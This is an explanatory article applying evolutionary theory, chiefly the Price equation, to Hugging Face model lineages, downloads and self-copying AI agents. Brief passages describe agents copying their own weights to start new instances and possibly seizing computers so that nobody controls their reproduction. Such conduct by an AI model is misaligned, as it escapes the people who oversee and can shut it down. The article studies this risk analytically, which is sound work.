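# Natural selection among open-weight model derivatives and self-copying AI agents

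## What makes selection strong?

Natural selection is the process by which a heritable trait becomes more or less common in a population because its carriers leave more or fewer offspring than others do. Charles Darwin described it in animals and plants, but it does not require cells or genes. Since the early 1990s, researchers have run small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and adapt inside a simulated world. In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *PNAS* that the same process might soon take hold among AI systems. Their abstract, as reprinted by The Living Library, defines "evolvable AI" as AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

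Two settings come closest to this. One is the sharing of modified copies of openly released models. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba publishes Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that anyone can download. Suppose a developer trains it further on medical questions and puts the result on Hugging Face, a website where people publish and download models. Someone else compresses that version to run on a phone, and a third person blends it with a variant of their own. Each result is a derivative, and the chain of modifications linking them is a lineage. Hugging Face holds a great many derivatives, and they compete for the attention of people who might download or build on them.

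The other setting is an AI agent that copies itself. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which an agent that can run commands and access the file system copies its own model file and starts a second instance from the copy. Xudong Pan and colleagues have shown agents doing this in tests. The model can be copied this way without anyone choosing it. If such agents ever competed, they would compete for machines to run on.

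### Models and agents

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts and which determine how the model responds to any input. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published this file. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it, so releasing the weights matters much more for selection than offering access through a website.

There are four common ways to make a derivative. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen body of text, which shifts the weights slightly. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed; it takes little compute to train and does nothing without the original model. Quantization stores each weight with less precision, which shrinks the file but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Merging combines the weights of several models, often by some form of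 averaging, so the derivative has more than one parent.

An agent is a model whose output has effects beyond the chat window. Software called a harness runs that output as commands or web requests, returns the results to the model and repeats. The harness also stores the agent's instructions, notes and tools, which can change while the weights stay fixed. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites Continual Harness, a recent system in which an agent refines its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one uninterrupted run. Both the weights and the harness could therefore hold traits that a copy might inherit.

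### Variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction

A population evolves by natural selection when its members differ in some trait, offspring tend to resemble their parents in that trait, and the trait affects how many offspring a member leaves. All three conditions are necessary. An agent that copies its weight file exactly, for instance, produces no variation, so Hintze argues that it would multiply without evolving.

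Self-copying is not one of the things that make selection strong, though people often assume it is. Hintze gives the example of bus timetables, which planners improve with genetic algorithms. These programs copy candidate timetables, alter them at random and keep the better ones. Selection improves the timetables even though they cannot copy themselves. The same is true of a model that depends on a human to fine-tune it, although self-copying would change who controls the process.

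Training also differs from selection in the sense used here, because training changes the weights of one model, while selection changes which models make up a population. Dalla Riva (2026) separates the two in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, a mathematical study of small language models. He derives which distinctions a single model must preserve to predict its training text as well as possible, without assuming a population. His result about competition between models holds only under explicit assumptions about heredity, variation and selection in their lineages. Anyone who claims that "evolution favours" some trait in AI should state those assumptions too.

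A variant's fitness is the expected number of its offspring that can themselves reproduce. Hintze built a tiny language model that outputs a program, which then trains the next model. Of the first model's 20 offspring, 14 were exact copies, a copy fidelity of 70%. The other six had copying errors, all of them fatal. Counting all 20 would overstate the model's fitness, because those six could not reproduce.

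The word "expected" matters just as much, because it separates selection from drift. If a hundred models are identical except for harmless quirks, and one happens to be mentioned in a popular newsletter, it might end up with five derivatives while most of the others get one or none. Its quirk then becomes more common through drift, because the quirk didn't cause the extra derivatives. Selection concerns only the part of a variant's reproductive success that could have been expected in advance. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) makes this separation exact by defining fitness as an average over all the ways things could have turned out, which removes chance from the selection term.

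Drift matters most in small populations. Suppose 20% of parents carry a useless trait and chance alone assigns each offspring to a parent. With 140 offspring, the trait's share will typically be within 3 or 4 percentage points of 20%. With 14 offspring, it will typically shift by about 11 points, and an observer who saw only one generation could easily mistake that shift for the effect of an advantage.

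### The Price equation

George Price, an American chemist turned evolutionary theorist, found a compact way to write down what happens to a trait between one generation and the next:

**change in mean trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄**

Here z is the value of the trait in a parent, w is the number of offspring the parent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w over all parents. Δz is the offspring's average trait value minus the parent's. E means the average over parents. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when parents with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, negative when they tend to leave fewer, and zero when there is no linear relationship between the two.

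The covariance term is selection, the change that comes only from some parents contributing more to the next generation than others. The remaining term is transmission, the change that comes from offspring differing systematically from their parents. It is weighted by w because a parent with many offspring has more chances to pass the trait on inaccurately.

The derivation starts with the mean of the offspring generation, which is the average of z + Δz with each parent weighted by its number of offspring, or E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the parents' mean, z̄, leaves (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄, which is the covariance term by definition, plus E(wΔz)/w̄. Gardner measures fitness relative to the average, so w̄ equals 1 and the same formula can be written without it.

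Suppose 20 of 100 variants carry a trait and leave 3 offspring each, while the other 80 lack it and leave 1 each. The value of z is 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest. There are 60 + 80 = 140 offspring, so w̄ is 1.4. The average of wz is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the covariance is 0.6 − 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.32. Dividing this by w̄ gives a selection term of 0.229. If copying is faithful, the transmission term is zero and the trait rises from 20% to 43%, which matches a direct count of 60 carriers among the 140 offspring.

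Suppose instead that 30% of the carriers' offspring lose the trait. Selection is as strong as before, because the parents' traits and offspring numbers have not changed. But the transmission term is now 0.2 × 3 × (−0.3)/1.4, or −0.129, which cancels more than half of the gain from selection. The trait reaches only 30% of the offspring (42 of 140).

The gap widens if the same numbers hold in every generation. With faithful copying, the trait reaches 69% of the population in the second generation and 87% in the third, and eventually approaches 100%. With the 30% loss, it levels off at 55%. If more than two thirds of the carriers' offspring lost the trait, it would die out, even though carriers leave three times as many offspring as their rivals.

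Transmission can also push a trait upward. Suppose all 100 variants leave the same number of offspring, but one in ten of the non-carriers' offspring acquire the trait because the people who modify models like to add it. The trait's share rises from 20% to 28%, even though the selection term is zero. This is a trend, a directed change along lineages, and it would stop as soon as the modifiers lost interest, but the rising share alone would look very much like adaptation. The distinction comes up constantly with models but hardly ever with wild animals, because no one steers their mutations.

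Gardner also splits the selection covariance into a slope (how steeply fitness rises with the trait) multiplied by a variance (how much the trait varies among parents). In the example, the slope is 2, because variants with the trait leave 3 offspring and those without it leave 1. The variance is 0.16, so the product is again 0.32. If only 1% of variants had carried the trait, the same threefold advantage would have raised its share to only 2.9%. While a trait is rare, even a very useful one spreads slowly in percentage points, and a run of bad luck can wipe it out.

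Critics have long called the Price equation empty because it is true by definition and predicts nothing about any particular population. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the opposition. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs to hear exactly that. This seems right. We can't use the equation to predict whether AI systems will evolve to be obedient or selfish, but it shows which quantities we would have to measure first, and it makes it hard to present a change in transmission as selection.

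### A ceiling on selection

Often nobody has measured the trait, but counting offspring is easier. The counts alone are enough to calculate the opportunity for selection, a measure the geneticist James Crow introduced. It is the variance of fitness divided by the square of its mean. In the example, the variance is 0.2 × 1.6² + 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.64 and the squared mean is 1.96, so the opportunity for selection is 0.33.

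The opportunity for selection is the fraction by which average fitness would grow in a single generation if offspring inherited fitness perfectly. Here average fitness would rise by 33%, from 1.4 to 1.86. For any other trait, selection can move the mean by at most the trait's standard deviation times the square root of the opportunity, because a covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). *Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits* (2024) derives the same kind of bound for populations that change continuously. The limit is useful because it covers even traits that are difficult or impossible to measure, as *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides* explains in a study of rats.

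The worked example reaches this ceiling exactly. The trait has a standard deviation of 0.4, the square root of the opportunity for selection (0.33) is 0.57, and their product is 0.229, the same result the Price equation gave. They match because the trait accounts for every difference in fitness in that population, which almost never happens in a real one. Suppose the same 100 variants have a second trait, a habit of ending answers with an exclamation mark, which occurs in 4 of the 20 successful variants and 16 of the 80 others. The opportunity for selection is still 0.33, but the covariance between the habit and fitness is zero, so selection does not change how common the habit is. Finding out how strongly selection acts on a trait therefore requires measuring the trait as well as the offspring. Biologists do this when they calculate a selection differential, the covariance between a trait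 and relative reproductive success. *More than just noise* (2021), a simulation study of mate choice, computes both the opportunity for selection and the selection differential and treats them as measures of different things.

Chance variation in offspring number makes the ceiling on selection look higher than it is. Suppose all 100 variants are equally good and offspring are distributed among them independently and at random, with an average of 1.4 each. The counts then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the index is 1.4/1.96, or 0.71. That is more than twice the figure in the example, even though the variants don't differ in fitness. van Daalen and Caswell (2017), in *Lifetime reproductive output*, call this an "apparent" opportunity for selection, and they recommend calculating how much variance chance alone would produce before invoking differences between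 individuals. Chance can produce much of the pattern usually seen in empirical counts, where most individuals leave few or no offspring and a handful leave many, even though that pattern seems to suggest large differences between individuals.

In *Partitioning variance in reproductive success, within years and across lifetimes*, Waples (2023) points out that the same variance in offspring number sets both the rate of drift and the scope for selection. In a very unequal population, drift is therefore strong, and selection may be too. He suggests subtracting the part of the index that random reproduction would generate, which is 1 divided by the mean number of offspring. If the 3 and 1 in the example are expected numbers, and actual numbers follow a Poisson distribution around them, the raw index is about 1.04, and subtracting 0.71 recovers the true value of 0.33. The correction works because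 each offspring arrives independently of the others. Where one success makes the next more likely, chance produces more variance than the formula removes.

Chance differences in lifespan also affect how many offspring individuals leave. Waples attributes about a quarter of the variance in lifetime reproduction in a population of Dutch great tits to random variation in how long the birds lived. Similarly, a model that has been online for two years has had more time to collect derivatives than one released last month, regardless of how good either model is.

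Field biologists have sometimes mistaken chance differences in mating success for selection. *Disentangling the causes of temporal variation in the opportunity for sexual selection* (2023) compares observed mating data from several species with simulations in which animals mated at random. The estimated opportunity for sexual selection, a measure of how unequal mating success is, often did not differ between the two. One exception was male squirrel monkeys, for which the observed figure exceeded the simulated range by the third day of sampling because the largest male accounted for 70% of the copulations. The simulations left out much of each species' mating behaviour, but researchers studying AI should still make the same comparison with a random baseline, because inequality between models is enormous and easy to mistake for selection.

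### Breeders and ecosystems

The direction of selection, as distinct from its strength, depends on what counts as success. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control which AI systems reproduce, as a farmer does with cows. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems reproduce in an open environment where no one sets the criteria, and whatever copies itself best becomes common, as with rats in a city. The philosopher Maarten Boudry draws a similar line between domestication and blind evolution in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He thinks the dangerous regime is further off than the *PNAS* paper suggests. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry maintain in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even human-controlled breeding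 can go wrong.

Neither definition fits open-weight derivatives perfectly. A person makes or commissions each one, as in breeding, but no single breeder sets the goal. The criterion emerges from very many separate choices about what to download and build on, and it could well be one that none of those people would have picked. Applying the Price equation here requires first deciding what counts as an offspring. A new derivative that others can modify in turn is a better candidate than a download, because most downloaded copies may sit on a disk and have no descendants. Merges complicate the count, since they have several parents. One also has to know how much of a parent's behaviour survives fine-tuning, quantization and other changes, and whether people choose a model for its traits or because it is already at the top of the page.

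Reproduction is clearer for agents. It happens when a working copy starts on another machine, and the copy counts towards fitness only if it can make further copies. Inheritance is less clear. An agent that carries its own weight file passes on everything in it, but one that runs on a company's model through the internet has no weights to copy and can pass on only what its harness holds. Rana and Singh list prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies as things that might persist from one agent to the next, and each could have a different copy fidelity. The developer who launched the agent may decide which variants multiply, or the cloud company that can shut it off may do so. If the copies can pay for or seize the computers they need, it may be that nobody decides.

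## Do open-weight derivatives inherit traits?

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so it necessarily inherits something. Selection also requires that the traits that affect success survive several rounds of modification by different people. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) looked for inheritance among all 1.86 million models that were public on Hugging Face at the time.

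### Family trees

Each model on Hugging Face has metadata, a short structured record that lists such things as its licence, task and supported languages. The metadata also names the parent model if the uploader chooses to report it. Laufer and colleagues used these reports to link parents to children. They found 147 members in the family of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. IBM's original has 18 children, of which 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantizations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children, yet the family extends over five generations.

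Some lineages on the site run to nearly 40 generations, but most are very short. The study covers 191,072 fine-tuning links between a parent and a child. The parent is itself a fine-tune of another model in only 40,922 of them (21%), and the chain goes back at least one more generation in 10,965 (6%). Most fine-tunes are therefore direct children of a model at the top of its family tree, so selection has had few generations in which to accumulate small advantages.

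To measure resemblance, the researchers treated the metadata as a stand-in for DNA. They counted the terms in each model's record and gave more weight to terms that few models share. They then used these weighted counts to score the similarity of pairs of models from 0 (no terms in common) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). They repeated the comparison with two other measures, and also with model cards, the free-text pages on which developers describe their models. All six combinations of measure and text showed the same general pattern, in which members of a family resemble each other more than random pairs do, and the resemblance fades as the number of links between them grows.

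The researchers also followed individual traits from parent to child. The licence changed in 15% of 320,065 inheritances. To see whether the changes had a direction, the researchers ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran from earlier to later in the list. In the best ordering they found, 84% of changes did, compared with the roughly half expected if licences changed back and forth at random. The ordering runs broadly from the restrictive licences of companies such as Google and Meta to permissive licences and "copyleft" ones, which allow reuse but require derivatives to stay open. For example, Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the licence. It is most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such terms, so some of the people making these changes may be breaking the parent's licence.

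The task changed from parent to derivative in 23% of inheritances, and 95% of those changes fit a single ordering of tasks, from basic jobs such as filling in missing words, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that this order mirrors the stages in which developers build AI systems.

Languages need a different measure, because a model can list several. The study divides the number of languages that parent and child share by the number that either lists, then subtracts the result from 1. If the parent lists English, French and German and the child lists French, German and Spanish, they share two languages out of four, so the mutation rate for that link is one half. Base models tend to list many languages, while their descendants list one or a handful, usually including English. The study found no comparable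 shift toward Chinese, even though Chinese companies were publishing more and more models.

A parent's model card is also about twice as long as its child's on average, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have a card with wording such as "automatically generated", which the researchers found only in fine-tunes and adapters. They infer that the software used to make these derivatives also writes their cards.

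Laufer and colleagues call all these directed changes "drift", but they are trends, because chance alone would not push them in one direction.

### Why siblings resemble each other more

Two fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which is the study's strangest result. Under asexual reproduction with random mutation, siblings would resemble the parent more than each other, since each is one step from the parent and two steps from the other.

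Two siblings can match less often than parent and child because a change in either sibling can make them differ. Suppose each child changes a given label with probability m, independently of its siblings. Parent and child then match with probability 1 − m. Two siblings match if neither has changed the label, which has probability (1 − m)², or if both have changed it to the same value, which is rare when there are many possible new values. With a mutation rate of 15%, parent and child match 85% of the time and siblings a little over 72%.

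Suppose that a child's label differs from its parent's with probability m, and that every child that changes the label changes it to the same new value. Siblings then match with probability (1 − m)² + m², which is greater than the parent-child probability of 1 − m only if m is more than one half. If 80% of children make the change, siblings match 68% of the time, and parent and child match 20% of the time. So for siblings to match more often than parent and child, most children in a family must make the same change. Licences and tasks change too seldom for this, unless the changes are concentrated in particular families.

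Part of the pattern may come from record-keeping. Each fine-tune has a tag that names its parent. Siblings share this tag and the parent lacks it, so siblings look alike even if they have nothing else in common. Laufer and colleagues don't describe removing the tag, but their measures count only the most frequent terms, so the size of its effect is unclear. Comparing model cards instead doesn't resolve this, because siblings may have cards generated from the same template. Very large families also dominate the average. The 191,072 fine-tuning links produce almost 120 million pairs of siblings, so the average fine-tune has about 1,250 siblings.

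Even so, the one-way changes in licences and tasks are good evidence of directed change, and this evidence doesn't depend on the sibling comparison. In the Price equation, directed change belongs to the transmission term. When nearly everyone changes a trait in the same direction, the differences between parent and derivative add up. If people were as likely to lengthen a model card as to shorten it, the differences would roughly cancel and the transmission term would be close to zero, however often cards changed.

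The documentation figures allow a rough estimate of both the transmission term and the selection term. An average over parent–child pairs counts each parent once per child, as the transmission term does, so that term is the average change in card length from parent to child, about −5,000 characters. If parents' cards are twice as long as their children's, the parents' cards in these pairs average about 10,000 characters. The average for all models with a card is 3,576. Models with long cards must therefore have far more derivatives than others, and the selection term is the difference between these two averages, about +6,400 characters.

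I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, because a few enormous cards distort the averages (the longest has 18 million characters) and the calculation includes derivatives that will never have derivatives of their own. But the two terms clearly have opposite signs. The positive covariance also doesn't show that long cards attract developers. Large companies write long cards and also release strong models, so developers may be choosing models for some other trait, such as strength, that tends to accompany a long card.

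### Labels and behaviour

The main weakness of this evidence is that metadata describes how people label and document models, not how the models behave. Changing a licence doesn't alter a model's weights, and a derivative of Qwen whose maker lists only English may still write good Chinese. Some of these trends may also reflect changes to Hugging Face itself, because a new field or default on the upload form affects what everyone reports.

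Parentage is uncertain too. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that nobody verifies the parent an uploader reports, and that honest uploaders sometimes omit it or get it wrong. If someone fine-tunes an existing medical version of Llama but lists only the original Llama as the parent, the new model appears in the tree as the medical version's sibling instead of its child. Errors like this would make lineages look shorter than they are and make parents and children look less alike than they are.

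Ogawa and colleagues tried to identify the true parent from behaviour instead. Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training text, and they expected a child to keep much of that increase even after further fine-tuning on something else. To compare how well two models fit a task, they calculated the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) that each model assigned to the correct answers, then subtracted one average from the other.

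Suppose one developer fine-tunes a base model on legal questions, and another fine-tunes the result on medical ones. The final model fits medical text much better than its parent does, but fits legal text about equally well. It fits both kinds of text better than the base model does. Improvement on only one task therefore suggests that the earlier model is a parent, while improvement on two suggests a grandparent. The fit gets worse if the models are compared in the wrong order, so the measure also shows which came first. TRACE-Edge, the main method, scores every possible parent–child pair this way and then finds the tree with the highest total score.

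They tested their methods on 25 small trees they built from three base models and seven tasks. With the original training examples as probes, TRACE-Edge identified the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in a tree of seven models. This is much better evidence of inheritance than matching labels, because the method could not work if each round of fine-tuning wiped out what the parent had learned. Descendants can also inherit weaknesses that nobody intended to pass on. They cite a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, who found that adversarial prompts (inputs written to make a model misbehave) written for one model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts written for unrelated models do.

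The test was easier than real life, though. Ogawa and colleagues used the same training settings throughout each tree, had access to every model in it and knew which tasks were involved. On Hugging Face, strangers fine-tune each other's models with whatever data and settings they like. Nobody chooses a model for how well it fits old training data, either. Neither study measures how closely a child's score on a useful trait follows its parent's across thousands of real lineages, which is what a biologist would want to know.

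Other researchers have inferred family trees from models' outputs or weights, much as biologists reconstruct them from DNA. PhyloLM, a 2025 method by Yax and colleagues, groups models by how similar their outputs are, but doesn't show which model descends from which. MoTHer, by Horwitz and colleagues, compares the weights themselves and uses the shape of their distribution to infer which model came first. It needs access to the weights, which are public for open-weight models. Applying such methods to Hugging Face could show how inaccurate the self-reported trees are.

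### Merging

Merging models resembles sexual reproduction and could speed up evolution considerably. Suppose one lineage has become good at medicine and another at giving short answers. Without merging, someone has to train the first lineage further to add the second skill, which takes compute and may damage the medical skill. Merging can combine both skills in one step, as recombination combines useful genes from two parents.

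Merging can also destroy variation, because it often averages the parents' weights, whereas genes stay separate when they recombine. If traits averaged too, a parent scoring 0 and a parent scoring 1 would have a child scoring 0.5, and repeated merging would leave all the models near the middle. Selection would then have less variation to act on. But averaging weights doesn't necessarily average behaviour, and a merged model may be better or worse than both of its parents.

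Merging matters less than fine-tuning for now. Laufer and colleagues found merges to be considerably rarer than other kinds of derivative, though they give no count. They left merges out of their similarity analysis because it requires each child to have a single parent, a restriction TRACE-Edge shares. If merging became common, they expect that almost all the separate families on Hugging Face could join into one connected network. Assigning a model to a single lineage would then make little sense, and using the Price equation would require dividing the credit for each child among its parents.

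### Downloads and derivatives

A model can reproduce in two senses. Downloading it makes another copy of the same model, while building on it makes a new variant, which extends the lineage.

The most downloaded model may not have the most derivatives. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the most downloaded model was Falconsai's detector of explicit images, which is probably useful for content moderation, while the model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev from Black Forest Labs. Automated software tests also download models repeatedly, as Hugging Face (2026) notes in its spring report, so a download may not mean that a person has used the model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses both downloads and derivatives to track the adoption of about 1,500 leading open language models.

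The number of derivatives has grown quickly. Hugging Face's spring report lists more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family. By August 2026 there were 151,448, according to a passage from the site's summer report that Constellation Research quotes. Developers added roughly 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of the year. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives, and Qwen had 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models combined.

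These totals depend heavily on what counts as a derivative. In the spring report, the Qwen figure rises from 113,000 to over 200,000 if it includes every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, about twice Hugging Face's number for the same month.

Derivative counts also cover a whole model family, so they don't measure the fitness of any one variant. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 open Qwen models. Even Hugging Face's lower count of derivatives works out to an average of about 330 per model. A company can gain a large share of all derivatives by releasing many models, even if none of them is unusually attractive to build on.

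Another problem is that many derivatives have no offspring. GGUF is a file format that people use to run compressed models on ordinary computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54. Converting a model may bring it to many more users, but fitness depends on offspring, not downloads, and Laufer and colleagues found that quantizations and adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to have offspring.

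### Are model lineages Darwinian?

Dalla Riva sets out formal conditions for treating models as an evolving population. In his account, the trait that evolves is a model's encoding, meaning which situations in the world its predictions tell apart and which they treat as the same. His first proposition is that model lineages form a Darwinian population if four conditions hold over some period:

- descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, training recipe or data;
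- lineages differ in their encodings because of modifications that they pass on;
- the better a lineage is likely to perform in use, the more likely people are to copy it, keep it or build on it;
- performance means that of the whole model across the relevant tasks.

The proof is short, because the conditions come close to restating heredity, variation and unequal reproduction. The proposition is still useful as a checklist.

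The first condition holds for fine-tunes, which start from their parent's weights, and the TRACE-Edge results suggest that they also keep part of what the parent learned. Dalla Riva also counts it as reproduction when a company trains a new model from scratch using last year's recipe. Laufer and colleagues don't, and they even treat two sizes of Qwen1.5 as the founders of separate families. If recipes and data matter more than fine-tuning does, their trees leave out the most important line of descent.

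Variation is easy to find in the labels. The encodings almost certainly vary too, since people fine-tune models on very different data, but nobody has measured that variation across the site.

The third condition is much less certain. Some models have far more derivatives than others, but that doesn't show that they performed better. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face attributes Qwen's lead to a steady stream of releases, a wide range of sizes and permissive licensing. These all make a model easier to adopt, regardless of how well it predicts. The fourth condition is also doubtful, because someone who wants a model to sort medical records may not care how well it does anything else.

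Dalla Riva's second proposition has stronger assumptions and a stronger conclusion than the first. It assumes that fitness depends only on performance and not on how common each variant is, that people choose parent models in proportion to fitness, and that the range of tasks stays roughly stable. Under these conditions, selection pushes the population toward models that preserve more of the distinctions their tasks require. He tested this on a population of tiny language models whose reproduction he controlled, and found a weak but persistent push in that direction.

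Hugging Face looks quite different from that experiment. When developers pick a model because many others have built on it, its fitness depends on its popularity. Conditions also change quickly. Hugging Face reports that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, which leaves little time for selection to act over several generations.

The directed changes are harder to judge. Dalla Riva thinks deliberate engineering doesn't undermine his result if it only speeds up the search for better performance on the same tasks, but is a serious problem if it changes the goal. Narrowing a multilingual model to English could be either kind of change. It might concentrate the model's capacity on what most users need, or it might suit one developer's project and make the model worse at everything else. Dalla Riva doesn't claim that today's commercial models meet his conditions, which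 he considers more plausible for small laboratory populations.

The third condition is the most worth testing, because without it there is no reason to expect selection to improve performance. Researchers could take models of the same size and licence that were released in the same month, measure each model's performance, and count how many of its derivatives later have derivatives of their own.

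## Do downloads select among models, or mostly reflect luck?

Developers have to download a model before they can modify it, so downloads are a natural place to look for selection. Good performance should spread if people mostly download the models that perform best, but if they download whatever is already popular, a few models will dominate regardless of quality.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 2.2 billion downloads. More than half of the site's 1.88 million models had fewer than 200 downloads each, and together these models accounted for only 2.4% of the total. The 2,875 most downloaded models (about one in 650) accounted for 49.6%.

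Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads until late 2022, then lost much of their share to hobbyists and volunteer groups adapting the image generator Stable Diffusion. Downloads became less concentrated, but concentration rose again in 2025 as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen grew.

Lambert and Brand found similar inequality among the leading language models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three other developers combined. Downloads also varied widely among models of similar size. By late May, the most downloaded model with 1 to 5 billion weights had 206.8 million, five times as many as the tenth.

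### What a download counts

Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download, including requests from bots and automated tests. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user, model and day. This removes many repeats, but a program that fetches the same model every morning still adds 365 downloads a year. For example, developers' tests of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, download OPT-125M, an old model that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

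To reduce this problem, Longpre and colleagues mostly count only downloads from a model's first year. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* compares this limit with a six-month limit and no limit. The six-month limit gives the same general pattern, but removing the limit makes models from before 2023 look much more popular than they probably are. The logs also leave out models that their owners have deleted or made private.

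Downloads can also understate use, since a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers from its own computers. Lambert and Brand estimate that a model with 1.5 billion weights routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, because it is cheaper to run and more convenient for automated tests. *Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (2025) also suggests that people mainly work with models small enough to run on their own machines. Downloads are therefore a poor measure of relative quality unless the models are of similar size.

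It is also unclear which model should get credit for a download. Three groups that mostly convert other people's models into more convenient formats had over 22% of the downloads of models released between August 2024 and August 2025. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit these downloads to the converted copy and sometimes to the original model. This choice matters for selection because a converted copy may be popular for its format, while its behaviour comes almost entirely from the original.

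### Inequality without selection

Imagine 100 models, of which one gets 1,000 downloads and the rest get 10 each. The mean is 19.9 and the variance is about 9,703, so the opportunity for selection, the variance divided by the squared mean, is about 24.5, a very high ceiling on the strength of selection. But suppose luck alone picked the winner, and 20 of the 100 models have some trait, such as a habit of giving short answers. There is a 20% chance that the winner has the trait, in which case models with the trait get about 60% of all downloads, and an 80% chance that it doesn't, in which case they get about 10%. Their expected share of downloads is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10%, or 20%, the same as their share of the models. In any single outcome, drift would either triple or halve that share.

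The ceiling on selection is even higher on Hugging Face. If the 2,875 top models in the logs shared their half of the downloads equally, and all the other models shared the rest equally, the opportunity for selection would be about 160. The real figure must be higher because downloads are also unequal within each group. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) used public totals instead and found that 249 of 714,018 models had 80% of downloads, for which the same calculation gives at least 1,800. It also found that 52 of 4,121 base models had 80% of the fine-tunes, which gives at least 50 for a measure closer to actual reproduction. None of these figures measures how much of the inequality comes from differences between the models.

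### Popularity that feeds on itself

People often choose what others have chosen, so small chance differences in downloads can grow into large ones. Suppose 100 equally good models start with one download each, and 10,000 people then pick one model each. If they pick at random, every model ends up with about 100 downloads, the leader has about 125, and the opportunity for selection is 0.01.

Now suppose that a model with twice as many downloads is twice as likely to be the next person's choice. The average is still about 100, but the leader typically gets more than 500, and the opportunity for selection rises to 0.99. The leader is no better than the other models and only happened to get a few of the first downloads. Waples suggests subtracting 1 divided by the mean to account for random reproduction, but this removes only 0.01, so nearly all of the inequality would look like selection.

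This simple process is still much too weak to explain the figure for Hugging Face, which is at least 160. Stronger feedback, differences in age and real differences in quality would each increase inequality, but we can't tell from the amount of inequality which matters most.

Bhandari and colleagues built a growth model that contains this kind of feedback. They borrowed it from a 2013 study of how scientific papers collect citations, and used it to describe how an open-weight model collects fine-tunes:

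**c(t) = e^(λΦ) − 1**

Here c(t) is the number of fine-tunes t months after release. Φ is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1 as the model ages. Two parameters set its shape: immediacy, which determines when most of the climb happens, and longevity, which determines how long it takes. The remaining parameter, λ, is the model's "relative fitness". (The original equation also has a scaling constant, which they set to 1.)

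Differentiating the equation shows that c(t) grows at a rate of λ × Φ′ × (c + 1), where Φ′ is the rate at which Φ increases. This creates feedback, because at any given age, growth is proportional to the number of fine-tunes a model already has, plus one. Growth slows only because Φ eventually levels off.

Once Φ reaches 1, a model's total number of fine-tunes is e^λ − 1, so its fitness, λ, is the natural logarithm of one more than that total. A model that ends up with 10 fine-tunes has a fitness of 2.4, and one that ends up with 1,000 has a fitness of 6.9. Because λ measures a model's eventual success on a logarithmic scale, it would be circular to say that a model got many fine-tunes because its λ was high. A model that owed all its fine-tunes to a famous uploader would have the same λ as one that got equally many through quality.

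Nor is λ fitness in the biological sense, because Bhandari and colleagues estimate it from what actually happened, including any luck.

They report that the curve fits most models well. This supports the idea that interest in a model usually rises quickly and then fades, but many different causes could produce such a curve, and having three adjustable parameters per model makes a good fit easier. They also suggest that models with similar fitness end up with similar numbers of fine-tunes, even if some start more slowly. The equation guarantees this, because the final total depends only on the fitness parameter, λ.

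The fit fails for a minority of models. Some fitted values of λ exceed 100,000, which would imply a final number of fine-tunes more than 43,000 digits long. The researchers acknowledge that sudden jumps in adoption can cause the fitting procedure to produce such extreme values.

Forecasting is a harder test than fitting, and the same equation failed it badly in one case. The researchers applied it to the first 20 days of downloads of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that attracted enormous attention in early 2025, and predicted 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. In May 2026, more than a year later, Lambert and Brand listed the model at 24.8 million downloads, about one fiftieth of the forecast.

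### Are the most popular models the best?

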